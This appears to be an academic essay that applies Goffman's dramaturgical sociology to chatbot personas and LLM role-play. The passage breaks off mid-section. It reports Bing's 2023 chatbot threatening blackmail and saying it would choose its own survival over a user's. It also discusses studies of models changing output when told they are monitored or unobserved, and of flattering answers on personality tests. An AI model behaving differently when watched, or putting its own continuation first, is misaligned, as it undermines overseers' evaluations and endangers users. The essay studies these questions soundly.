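# Goffman's Dramaturgical Sociology Applied to Chatbot Personas and LLM Role-Play

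## Goffman's account of everyday life as performance

Dramaturgical sociology describes face-to-face life in the language of the theatre. People perform, others watch, and both work to keep the performance going. The Canadian-born sociologist Erving Goffman set out the approach in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956). Writers on artificial intelligence now use the same vocabulary for chatbots, and it overlaps with how Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chatbots as role-players in *Nature* in 2023.

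The word "performance" can cover three different claims about a chatbot. The first is that companies present chatbots to users as characters. The second is that a chatbot's output changes with the audience described to it. The third, and strongest, is that something behind the character is performing it. Evidence for one claim need not support the others. Goffman's concepts are more precise than their popular versions and help distinguish the three claims.

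### A book from Shetland

Goffman spent a year on one of the smaller Shetland isles, gathering material for a doctoral dissertation on a community of crofters, or subsistence farmers. He finished it at the University of Chicago in 1953. *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* grew out of the dissertation, though the sociologist Greg Smith (2021), in *Dramaturgical frameworks and interactionism*, considers the dissertation in many respects richer and more general. A research centre at the University of Edinburgh published the first edition as a monograph. The enlarged New York edition (Goffman, 1959) kept the chapters and arguments and added examples and some new passages. The new material includes a section called "Staging and the Self" and a closing passage where Goffman retreats from the theatre comparison, both of which matter a good deal here.

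Goffman acknowledged that some of his evidence came from respectable research and some from "informal memoirs written by colourful people". His main example in the 1959 introduction is a fictional character, an English holidaymaker posing on a Spanish beach. The book offers a framework that Goffman thought worth testing in case studies, but it does not test the framework itself. A citation of Goffman therefore usually supports a way of describing something, not a measured result.

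The Shetland material comes from Goffman's own observations. The best of it concerns the island's tourist hotel, which a married couple from crofting families owned and ran.

### In front of the guests

The hotel's guests expected middle-class service, and the couple and their staff provided it. Goffman calls this a performance, which he defines as everything a participant does on a given occasion that influences the other participants in any way. The definition is wide enough to include a maid's greeting and the way she carries a tray. A performance does not require pretence or a script. Smith points out that Goffman was wary of the word "script" because a performer in everyday life follows a pattern without the fixed outcome of *Hamlet*.

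A performance needs a front, the standard equipment observers use to work out what sort of situation they are in. Goffman divides it into setting, appearance and manner. The setting is the furniture, decor and layout, here of the dining room and the other rooms the guests used. Appearance covers the signs of a performer's social status, such as clothing or insignia, and manner covers the signs of how the performer means to behave, for example haughtily or meekly. Observers expect the three to agree. The guests took for granted a certain social distance between the proprietor who had answered their letters and the porters and maids who carried luggage upstairs, polished the guests' shoes each night and emptied the chamber pots.

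Different occupations can also use the same front. Goffman noticed that chimney sweeps and perfume clerks in London had both started wearing white lab coats. A customer who knows what a lab coat means can categorize either worker at once, which is convenient but sometimes has disastrous results.

At first, the hotel's owners did not believe in their own show. They had set aside their own ideas of how to live and put on a display for the customers. Goffman calls a performer sincere if he believes in the impression his performance fosters, and cynical if he neither believes in it nor has any ultimate concern with what the audience believes. "Cynical" is less of an insult than it sounds, since it also describes a doctor who gives out a placebo for the patient's own good. People move between the two positions. Over four or five years, the hotel couple grew less cynical, became more middle class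 themselves, and came to like the selves that their guests attributed to them.

Goffman's introduction also allows for performers who have no plan. Some people calculate the impression they make, some calculate it without quite realising, and others express themselves in a certain way because their group or status demands it. The traditions of a role can even lead a person to give a well-designed impression although he is "neither consciously nor unconsciously disposed" to create one. If the others then act as though he had conveyed something, Goffman is willing to say that he has "effectively" conveyed it. For Goffman, then, an impression does not prove that the performer intended it. The cynical performer is only one case, and, as Smith argues, critics who accuse the whole theory of treating people as schemers have read it carelessly.

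### Behind the kitchen door

The dining room was the hotel's front stage, or front region, where the staff performed, and the kitchen was its back stage. Goffman defines a back region as a place where the impression fostered by a given performance is "knowingly contradicted as a matter of course". Performers keep the audience out of this region, where they store props, rehearse, check each other's costumes and step out of character.

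The 1959 edition describes the contradictions in the hotel kitchen. The fourteen-year-old scullery boy and the owner, who was over thirty, called each other by first name. Owners and staff ate mostly boiled food together off oilcloth and drank tea from cups without saucers. The manager sometimes kept his cap on. The scullery boys spat accurately into the coal bucket, and the women rested with their legs up.

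Some of the kitchen practices would have alarmed the guests more than the staff's table manners. Mould sometimes formed on soup that had yet to be used, and wet socks dried on the steaming kettle. When guests asked for freshly made tea, the staff brewed it in a pot with weeks-old leaves caked to the bottom. They rolled half-used pats of butter back into shape and sent them out again, and when rushed they emptied and wiped used glasses instead of washing them. Goffman adds in a footnote that none of this is extreme, and that a close look behind the scenes of any middle-class home in a Western city would probably find discrepancies as great.

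Because of all of this, the maids and the owners fought over the door between the kitchen and the dining room, and somebody banged it shut or shoved it open nearly every day. The maids wanted it open because it was easier to carry trays through, they could see whether the guests were ready, and they had taken the job partly to be near such people. They were already playing servants, so a guest who glanced in did them little harm. The owners wanted it shut because a glimpse of their kitchen habits would have discredited the middle-class role that the guests attributed to them. Goffman suggested a kick-door or a small window to peep through.

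The maids and owners disagreed about the door but still belonged to one performance team, Goffman's term for a set of people whose close co-operation is needed to create a particular impression. Sharing an employer is not enough to make people a team; they must stage something together. A team resembles a secret society in that it conceals how its members co-operate. The hotel's guests know who works there, but not what the staff hide, what they reuse or who covers for whom.

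### What audiences notice and what they let pass

Rolling the butter and shutting the door are both impression management, the work of controlling what an audience comes to believe about a performer. Goffman separates the expression a person gives, mainly in words, from the expression he gives off, which is everything that others take as a sign of what he is like. Words are easier to control. In another Shetland meal that Goffman describes, a crofter's wife served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listened with a polite smile while he praised them. She also watched how quickly the fork went to his mouth and how heartily he chewed, and used that to check the praise.

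People who know about such checks can try to manage them as well. Islanders liked to watch from inside a dark cottage as an approaching neighbour put on a sociable face just before reaching the door. Some neighbours realised this and put on the face while still far away. In principle, each side could keep adjusting to the other indefinitely. Goffman guessed, without offering any measurements, that the watcher usually keeps the advantage, because people seem better at seeing through faked spontaneity than at producing it.

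Performers protect their own impressions through what Goffman calls defensive practices, and audiences usually help them through protective practices, or tact. A guest who noticed socks on the kettle and went on discussing the weather would be showing tact. Goffman thought few impressions could survive without it. Performers and audiences thus reach a "working consensus", an agreement less about the facts than about whose claims everybody will honour for the time being. This consensus is also moral, because someone who presents himself as a certain kind of person asks to be treated accordingly, and others hold that he ought to be what he claims. When the impression breaks down, everyone involved is typically embarrassed.

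In his 1955 essay "On Face-Work", Goffman defined face as the positive social value a person claims in an encounter through the line of conduct others assume he is following. A person can lose face or save it, and the others present usually help him save it.

### Back stage is not where the true self lives

Goffman writes that the performer can relax back stage and drop his front, but the people in the hotel kitchen had moved from one set of manners to another. Even potato peelings had their proper place, in a neat pile beside the eater. A popular version of Goffman's account instead treats the front stage as a mask that comes off back stage. TheCollector's *Are We All Actors?*, an introductory article, describes back stage as the place where the actor can revert to an "everyday" self.

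Performers backstage are also an audience for one another. Goffman lists three limits on backstage informality. First, a team member wants teammates to see him as loyal and disciplined, someone who will keep the team's secrets and perform his part properly. Second, performers have to keep up one another's morale, which can mean insisting that a bad show went well. Third, when a team includes people of different ages, ethnic groups or sexes, its members keep up appearances across those lines. Goffman cites an account of wartime shipyards on the American West Coast, where men put away their pin-ups and muttered their swear words when women came to work there, although the women clearly knew those words already.

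Goffman's last point on the subject is the hardest to reconcile with the popular version of his account. A person can grow so used to the front-stage character that relaxing becomes a performance. He feels obliged to be chummy and coarse backstage, and this may be more of a pose than the role he was resting from.

"Front" and "back" describe how a place is used for a particular performance at a particular time. An executive's office is a front region when it displays his rank to visitors, and a back region an hour later when he takes off his jacket and drinks there with his equals. Seeing someone's backstage behavior therefore shows an observer what the performer was keeping from one audience, but that alone does not show who the performer really is.

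### Performer and character

In the section he added in 1959, Goffman divides the individual into a character and a performer, rather than locating the self backstage, in the kitchen. The character is the figure, usually a creditable one, that the performance leads an audience to see. The performer is the "harried fabricator of impressions" who has to create that effect.

Goffman's claim about the character is radical. He argues that a well-staged scene leads the audience to attribute a self to the character, so this self is "a product of a scene that comes off" and not its cause. People commonly assume instead that the self they see in someone sits inside that person's body and causes the behaviour. In the hotel, the genteel proprietor whom the guests met was the product of a dining room, a shut door, maids who kept a respectful distance, and guests who read all these signs in the expected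 way. Without any one of these, the character would be harder to sustain, even though the man would be the same. Goffman describes the man's body as a peg on which people jointly hang a self for a while.

After the peg, where readers who like this passage tend to stop, Goffman describes the performer as more than an effect of the scene. The performer can learn a part, and he has fantasies and dreams, some of triumph and some of exposure. He wants teammates and audiences, is considerate of them, and can feel deep shame, which makes him careful. Goffman calls these attributes "psychobiological", but adds that they seem to arise out of close dealings with the problems of staging performances, and he does not explain how both can be true. The distinction between character and performer is still clear enough to use. What an audience sees is evidence about the character, but a claim about the performer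 needs further support. Goffman could take the performer's capacity for shame for granted because his performer was a human being.

### Where Goffman stopped the comparison

Goffman did not think that life is theatre. In the preface to *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, he concedes that the stage shows make-believe, while life presumably shows things that are real and sometimes not well rehearsed. He also notes that theatre involves three parties: a player in character, the other characters, and an audience that would not be there if the events were real. Life involves only two, because the people to whom someone plays a part are also the audience.

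In the last pages of the 1959 edition, Goffman admits that pressing "a mere analogy" so far was partly "a rhetoric and a maneuver". Nothing real can happen to a character on a stage, although the actor's professional reputation may suffer. A confidence man's invented character has real consequences of a kind that a stage character does not. But staging either character takes the same techniques as honest everyday conduct, because the actor, the swindler and the hotel maid all have to sustain one definition of the situation against whatever might upset it. Goffman's real subject was how people do this in one another's immediate physical presence. He wrote of the stage analogy that "Scaffolds, after all, are to build other things with", and that they should be put up with a plan to take them down.

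Goffman also limited his account to Anglo-American society in both editions. In the Edinburgh edition, he warned against applying it uncritically to societies with other rules about privacy and display.

Scholars disagree about how much of the framework Goffman gave up. Smith reports Philip Manning's view that the 1959 additions show Goffman already doubting it as it became famous, but Smith reads them as the start of a long reworking. In his last book, in 1981, Goffman dropped the "large literary claim" that life is a stage and kept a small technical one, that talk has theatrical requirements built into it. This later claim depends less on physical settings, but it is still about people talking.

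### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot begins as a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which will continue more or less any document. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce nine more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations in which an assistant replies well,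 then adjusting it towards replies that human raters or automatic scoring prefer. The company that offers the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The user normally does not see these instructions, which may set the chatbot's name, tone, task and limits. The user meets a persona, the stable name, manner and apparent traits that the chatbot presents.

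## Arguments for and against reading a chatbot as a performer

The persona that a user meets looks a good deal like a character in Goffman's sense. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make an influential argument for treating it as one in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Words like "knows" and "wants" make a chatbot sound more human than it is, but few people can follow prose that uses the technically exact alternatives. Shanahan and colleagues therefore keep the everyday words but apply them to a character that the chatbot plays. On this view, a chatbot plays someone who wants to help a customer, without wanting to help the customer itself.

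### From script to improvisation

Shanahan and colleagues begin with a base model and a dialogue prompt, which serves as a system prompt. The prompt contains a short description of the assistant, then sample dialogue with each speaker's name before their lines, as in a printed play, and finally a cue for the user. Software adds what the user types, and the model continues the text. Because the model learned from human writing, the most likely next line for a courteous assistant is a courteous one.

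The conversation soon goes beyond the script. The model continues a text that includes everything either side has written, so a user can move the character far from the one its designers described, sometimes without meaning to. The training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews, which give the model many other roles to play.

Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an ordinary actor misleads. An actor studies one role beforehand, whereas an LLM only computes probabilities for the next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), and many different characters could plausibly be speaking the tokens so far. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare the chatbot to "a performer in improvisational theatre". They call the model, together with its sampling process and user interface, a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. The simulacra that fit the text so far, usually several, form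 what they call a "superposition", and each new token makes some of them less likely. The term comes from physics, but here it means only a probability distribution over characters.

### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot takes the first role, and the user learns that the object is man-made, smaller than a shoebox and usually found in a kitchen. A human player would have had a particular object in mind from the start, but the chatbot has not recorded one. Its answers only have to agree with one another, and a corkscrew, a teaspoon and an egg timer all still fit. When the user gives up, the chatbot names the corkscrew. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name the egg timer instead.

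Both replies start from the same text, so if that text had already settled the object, the answer should not have changed. But a chatbot that names the corkscrew every time has not necessarily settled on it in advance, because the questions may have left no other likely answer. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest an easy fix, which is to have the chatbot write the object down in a hidden note. A chatbot that does this, and keeps the note, will pass the test as a person would. The game therefore illustrates how plain sampling works and does not show a permanent limit on chatbots.

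Regenerating a response can also help distinguish kinds of falsehood. An invented fact tends to vary between attempts, while an outdated one stays the same. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a liar may also be consistent, but it has to adjust the lie to its listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer facing two buyers, one who knows the car's mileage and one who knows its age. The dealer must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a user who plays both buyers in turn can detect the lies.

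### Bing in February 2023

Shanahan and colleagues' main real-world example is Microsoft's Bing search engine, which incorporated a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in February 2023. Users reported that the chatbot threatened blackmail, declared its love and lamented its existence. It told one user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it "would probably choose [its] own". Shanahan and colleagues recognise stock roles in this behaviour, such as the rejected lover and the science-fiction machine that attacks people to protect itself. Once a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the model becomes more likely to continue it as the story would.

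Users also contribute to the chatbot's performance. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), which applies linguistic anthropology to LLMs, examines the journalist Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot, known inside Microsoft as Sydney. Roose asked personal questions with many verbs of thinking and feeling, which invited answers about inner states, and he often appealed to friendship to get around a refusal. He and the chatbot accused each other of being impolite, and both apologised.

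Shanahan and colleagues accept that such an outburst shows that the base model can support nasty characters. But they deny that it reveals what the chatbot is really like, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". In their account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even simulated ones, so they reject the claim that something with an agenda performs behind the character.

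A machine with real grievances and a machine continuing a story about such a machine could produce the same transcript, so Bing's behavior does not prove Shanahan and colleagues right. They prefer the second explanation because of how developers build LLMs, and their argument depends on that reason.

### Where Goffman comes in

The May 2023 preprint by Shanahan and colleagues does not cite Goffman. *Nature* published the paper that November with a nearly identical abstract, and later writing, including some of Shanahan's own, made the connection to Goffman. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) cites Goffman for the point that people take on different personas in different situations. Shanahan adds that we can always speak of the "person behind the mask" with people but not with chatbots, which lack even the biological needs that all animals share.

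Goffman was less sure about the person behind the mask. He saw the character's self as a product of the scene, which closely fits the role-play account. A chatbot's user, prompt and interface could fairly easily stand in for the audience, role and setting that *Value Faces* (2026) lists as parts of Goffman's scene. The fit may even be better than for Goffman's hotel. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) notes that anyone can copy or edit a chatbot's transcript and have a different model continue it, which is like changing Goffman's peg, the body that a self hangs on, mid-sentence.

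*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes much further. It treats the character as a real entity that arises in the conversation and has a mind, and the LLM as a mindless engine underneath. Its argument is that nobody can predict the conversation efficiently without referring to the character's mental states. That test looks too generous, because readers also need to refer to Sherlock Holmes's beliefs to predict what he will do next, and few of them conclude that he has a mind.

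### Goffman's terms at a parcel company

A hypothetical parcel company runs a chatbot called Robin that answers questions about late deliveries. The company instructs Robin in its system prompt to be warm and brief, to apologise for delays, and to pass any claim above £50 to an employee.

| Goffman's term | The Shetland hotel | The parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Dining room | Chat window on the website |
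| Manner | Respectful distance | Warm, brief replies |
| Audience | Guests | Customer |
| Character | Genteel proprietor | Robin |
| Performer | The crofter who owns the hotel | The model, the company or both? |
| Back stage | Kitchen | System prompt, training or somewhere else? |

Lee (2026) argues in *Agentic Social Affordance Framework (ASAF)* that users rely on an AI agent's name, role and tone to decide what to expect from it and how far to trust it, and that these features do not mask a "true self".

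The performer is harder to identify. The model generates Robin's words, but on the role-play account it has no stake in them. The company wrote the instructions and has a stake in what Robin says, but nobody there knows what Robin will tell the next customer. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, call designers "latent actors" because their choices determine which roles a system can sustain.

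The company's staff are a team in Goffman's full sense, but the model is closer to their equipment than to a teammate. Goffman's teammates keep secrets and worry about one another's loyalty, whereas a model that reveals its system prompt has not betrayed anyone. However, *The Drama Machine* (2024) describes two linked models, an "Ego" and a "Superego", as a Goffman team whose exchanges form a back region, though it concedes that its comparison with a model's inner deliberation is at most metaphorical.

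Writers also disagree about where the back stage is. Lee puts it in the model's computation, which users cannot inspect whatever the designers do. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) puts it in conversations in which the model is told that it is isolated. But for Goffman, a back region is where performers contradict the impression they give on the front stage, so concealment alone does not create one. Robin's system prompt mostly specifies that impression. Training shaped the model earlier, and the model does not return to it between customers. A message saying that nobody is watching is more text for the model to continue. The best match for the hotel kitchen is probably the company's office, where staff can joke about the customers Robin has just called valued.

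### Does a performer need to be embarrassed?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. It replied that it was really sorry and that their trust was important to it. They compare such replies to the recorded apology that a bank plays to callers on hold. A full apology accepts blame, commits the speaker to doing better and comes with feelings such as guilt, though Magnus and colleagues admit that many human apologies fall short of this ideal. Their stronger argument is that apologising is an act that requires first-person attitudes, and that chatbots lack them.

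They also consider whether users could make believe, and grant that this may work for statements. A customer can treat "your parcel is in Leeds" as if someone had asserted it, and then check. But treating "I'm sorry" the same way tells the customer only about an imaginary Robin, not about the world.

Robin, the company's chatbot, lacks the capacity for shame that Goffman attributes to a performer. The company can lose face and pay for the lost parcel, so a meaningful apology has to come from the company. But Goffman defines a performance as a participant's activity that influences other participants, which requires neither shame nor intention. Robin's replies influence the customer, so they are a performance if Robin counts as a participant.

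Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues that a chatbot really converses. Denis compares conversation to multiplication, which a computer really performs, rather than to a storm, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet. When a researcher challenges a chatbot's objection and the chatbot reformulates it, each contribution changes the next, whereas a book cannot change in response to its reader. Denis calls this interactional reciprocity and distinguishes it from normative reciprocity, in which speakers answer for what they say. Denis attributes only the first to chatbots.

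The title calls such exchanges real and "not simulated". This is compatible with the position of Shanahan and colleagues, who say that the character is simulated, because a customer can have a real conversation with a simulated Robin. The title sounds like a rebuttal of their position, but Denis does not cite them.

### A prop in someone else's performance

In *The Presentation of Self in the Age of ChatGPT*, Klowait and Erofeeva (2025) treat AI as a prop in a performance whose actors, scripts, stages and audiences remain human. They study AI at work, where ChatGPT takes over routine tasks that clients seldom see, such as editing, summarising and first drafts, while workers keep the visible parts of the job that carry prestige. Workers also manage what others believe about their expertise, sometimes by hiding how much the AI did. Klowait and Erofeeva wrote the article with help from the leading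 AI models and present it as an example of the same self-staging.

Treating the chatbot as a prop works well for a consultant who passes off a generated draft as a morning's work. It works less well for Robin, because the customer sees no human performer and Robin itself replies to the customer. One could still call Robin a prop in the company's performance, but Robin produces everything the company says in the conversation.

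### Antidote or cause?

Ferrario and colleagues raise a different objection to Goffman. They follow the communication scholar Robert Arundale, who complains that Goffman's actor arrives with a script already learned. Arundale holds that people create roles together as they talk. On this view, a teacher's admission of not knowing something comes to count as honesty partly because the students respond with trust.

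The complaint is a little unfair to Goffman, who was wary of the word "script" and whose hotel guests did much to make the proprietor genteel. The complaint also fits chatbots less neatly than Ferrario and colleagues suggest. Arundale's roles need two parties, but they write that negotiation with a general-purpose chatbot runs one way, since the user assigns roles and the system assigns none in return.

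Ferrario and colleagues' warning about users does not depend on Arundale. A user first thinks that the system "understood" that ants and termites are not closely related, then that it thinks like an entomologist, and finally trusts its advice about a hornet nest on the porch. Ferrario and colleagues call this a social misattribution, meaning that the user credits the chatbot with a role that requires abilities it does not have. Convincing role-play makes this mistake easy, so they consider engagement with role-play a cause of anthropomorphism, whereas Shanahan and colleagues call the concept of role-play an "antidote" to it.

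Much of this disagreement comes from using "role-play" in two senses. Shanahan and colleagues recommend it as a way to describe what a chatbot is doing, while Ferrario and colleagues are worried about how people experience it during a conversation. An engineer may think more clearly after learning that Robin is a character, even though a customer who finds Robin sympathetic may trust it too much.

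Some disagreement remains, because Shanahan and colleagues also hoped to improve public discussion of AI and worried about vulnerable users. Neither paper tests whether telling those users "it is playing a part" protects them, though Ferrario and colleagues call for empirical work on misattribution.

### What further training might change

Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models, and they cautioned that the effect of further training was unclear and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". If training pushes a model towards one character in almost every conversation, it becomes harder to say that the character is merely one of many the model could play. This caveat applies to nearly every commercial chatbot, probably including Bing, their main example. They still thought the role-play description useful for such systems, partly because some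 forms of training had made models more likely to express a wish for self-preservation, and taking that wish literally seemed no wiser than it did with base models.

In his 2024 paper, Shanahan applies the account to chatbots that have had this further training, and describes what could narrow the gap between playing a part and the real thing. An assistant that plays at sending an email with a working email tool has sent an email. Goals and intentions in this narrow sense are already hard to tell from real ones. He argues that needs and desires are different because the assistant has no self worth preserving, though a longer life and a lasting memory might change how we should speak about that. He would consider the gap closed if researchers found mechanisms in a model that did the same job as those behind human behaviour.

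In his 2025 paper, Shanahan keeps the comparison to improvised theater and asks what a chatbot's "I" refers to. It could be the trained model, the process running on the company's computers, or a single conversation. He finds that speakers can switch between these meanings without confusion, and that none of the candidates is an enduring self. He limits the analysis to systems like the chatbots of early 2024, leaving out reasoning, tool use and memory across conversations. All three have since become common in commercial chatbots.

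## Controlled experiments on audiences, displayed thinking and trained personas

The claim that a chatbot's output changes with its audience is easy to test, because a few lines in a system prompt can describe the audience. The communication researchers Vinicius Covas and Jorge Alberto Hidalgo Toledo test it this way in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, treating monitoring as Goffman's front stage and isolation as his back stage.

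### A hundred debates

In April 2026, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Each debate had ten rounds and four agents, all with the same system prompt. The five conditions, with 20 debates each, differed only in how the prompt described the audience.

The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The parcel is in the van" has six words, five of them different, so its ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much the ratio rose between the first and last rounds. A higher ratio means a more varied vocabulary, not necessarily a better argument. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words like "the" recur.

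| What the prompt said about the audience | Rise in type-token ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without naming the university researchers | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditor is monitoring you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

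The order of the conditions is suggestive, but most of the differences between them could be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, vocabulary differed significantly only between debates monitored by university researchers and those with a passive audience (p = 0.034). The Goffman reading depends on the difference between monitored and unobserved debates, which was 4.3 points in the expected direction but not significant. With 20 debates per condition, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected, so the reading is neither proven nor refuted.

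The passive audience is a bigger problem for Goffman's account. His front region exists because there is an audience, so agents with a passive audience should have resembled the monitored agents more than isolated agents did. Instead, they had the smallest rise of all. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo suggest that being evaluated matters more than having someone present. That may be right, but it explains the result by evaluation rather than by the presence of an audience, as Goffman would. They still describe the passive audience as front-stage when discussing message length.

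The length result is more robust. Agents with a passive audience wrote longer messages than agents in every other condition (p < 0.001 for each comparison), although the difference was only about 3%, or six words. The description of the audience therefore changed the output slightly, but the change didn't follow the distinction between front and back stage.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also read the messages closely and found that the agents took much the same philosophical positions throughout, but monitored agents favoured numbered lists and bold headings, while unobserved agents wrote flowing prose. Unlike the staff in Goffman's hotel kitchen, the unobserved agents did nothing to contradict the front-stage impression.

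The paper's conclusion that human observers have a stronger effect than AI observers calls for similar caution, because vocabulary in the AI-auditor condition did not differ significantly from that in any other condition.

The replication also looks odd. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report two independent runs of four of the conditions. In three of them, the average rises agree to the first decimal place (24.8 and 24.8, 20.4 and 20.4, 17.4 and 17.4), and in the fourth they differ by half a point. Individual debates varied a great deal, so the gap between two runs of 20 should have a standard error of about 1.7 to 2.5 points. A match to the first decimal place should then happen roughly one time in fifty in any one condition. Four conditions run twice with 20 debates each would also make 160 debates, but the paper reports 100 in total. Overlap between the two runs would explain the match, but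 then they would not be independent. The replication adds little until someone checks the message logs, which the researchers offer on request.

### Taking a personality test

The debating agents read an explicit notice about who was watching. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether models could infer, without such a notice, that they were taking a personality test. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They varied how many items the model saw at once, because the test's purpose is hard to infer from one item but fairly obvious from twenty.

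As the number of survey questions in a batch grew from one to twenty, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of all five personality traits. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 88% of the population. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

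The shift may also arise because twenty answers in one text can influence each other. The model continues from what it has already written, so one flattering answer may lead to the next. Salecha and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers shifted even with one question at a time, about as much as they did with five questions and no announcement. Rewording every item in the negative roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with any statement may explain part of it but probably not all.

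These models are now several generations old, and the closest follow-up used a different design. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people and was told to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, answers shifted in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The newer models can evidently manage an impression on request, but the experiment doesn't show that they still do it unprompted.

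In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) described an invented tenant or job applicant, varied details such as sex and nationality, and asked for a rating. Sociologists use this method because people may guard their answers when asked about prejudice directly. About 500 people and eleven models answered each of four surveys. The human respondents showed familiar prejudices, for example against people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models reversed these prejudices and rated Syrians as more welcome than Poles or Ukrainians. These effects were particularly strong in models with further training as assistants, and Weeber and colleagues suspect that any mention of a marginalised group triggers answers learned in that training.

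If they are right, a model can give the desirable answer without guessing that anyone is judging it. Goffman also allowed for performers whose roles give a good impression without their planning it. Roles do affect the impression a model gives. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a shop assistant or a customer, and had a second model rate the personality it displayed. When no personality was specified, the shop assistant and the customer were rated more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. The role affected openness more than an explicit instruction to be open did.

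Questionnaires are also weak evidence about a performer because a model's answers may not match its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' self-reports with their behavior in tasks such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen models did much better, at 82%. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but barely changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion. In Goffman's terms, the expression most of these models gave in the questionnaires had little relation to their behavior in the tasks, which is closer to the expression they gave off.

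### Thoughts written for an audience

Many chatbots now display "thinking" text before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, cite Goffman and treat this text as self-presentation. They analysed responses from 234 people, who each took two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. One group saw thoughts about being caring and non-judgmental, another saw thoughts about giving expert, evidence-based guidance, and a third saw none.

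OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the thoughts and the advice, but from separate prompts. The advice prompt was the same for all three groups, so the displayed thoughts did not produce the advice that followed them. For the thoughts, the model was instructed to write a sentence or two on the chatbot's values and intentions without describing the exact reply.

| Average rating | Caring thoughts | Expert thoughts | No thoughts |
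|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |

Caring thoughts made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than expert thoughts or no thoughts did, and warmer than no thoughts did. Expert thoughts raised understanding and trust compared with no thoughts. Competence, respect and people's desire to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between conditions.

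The thoughts appeared in a pane for five seconds, and the group without thoughts had no pane. Comparisons with that group therefore mix the effect of the words with the effect of the wait. Some participants clearly took the wait as a sign of effort, and one wrote that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". The two groups that saw thoughts had the same wait, and Cox and colleagues report only one significant difference between these groups, in emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047).

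Displaying the thoughts also backfired for some people. One participant who saw expert thoughts expected a strategic, personal answer but got a basic one, and complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Others found the caring thoughts patronising or fake.

Goffman's back region works because the audience can't see into it. Cox and colleagues showed users a supposed back stage, scripting the chatbot's thoughts to make an impression. This suggests that a back stage shown to an audience works as a front, however candid it looks. Cooks in an open kitchen, for example, presumably behave as though diners are watching. Unlike the scripted thoughts, a reasoning model's text can feed into its answer, but once a company shows that text to users, it also shapes what they believe about the chatbot.

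### Looking for the character inside the model

Shanahan and colleagues denied that a base model has a true voice among its many characters, and they were unsure what further training would do. Researchers can now look for the trained character in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes and generates text.

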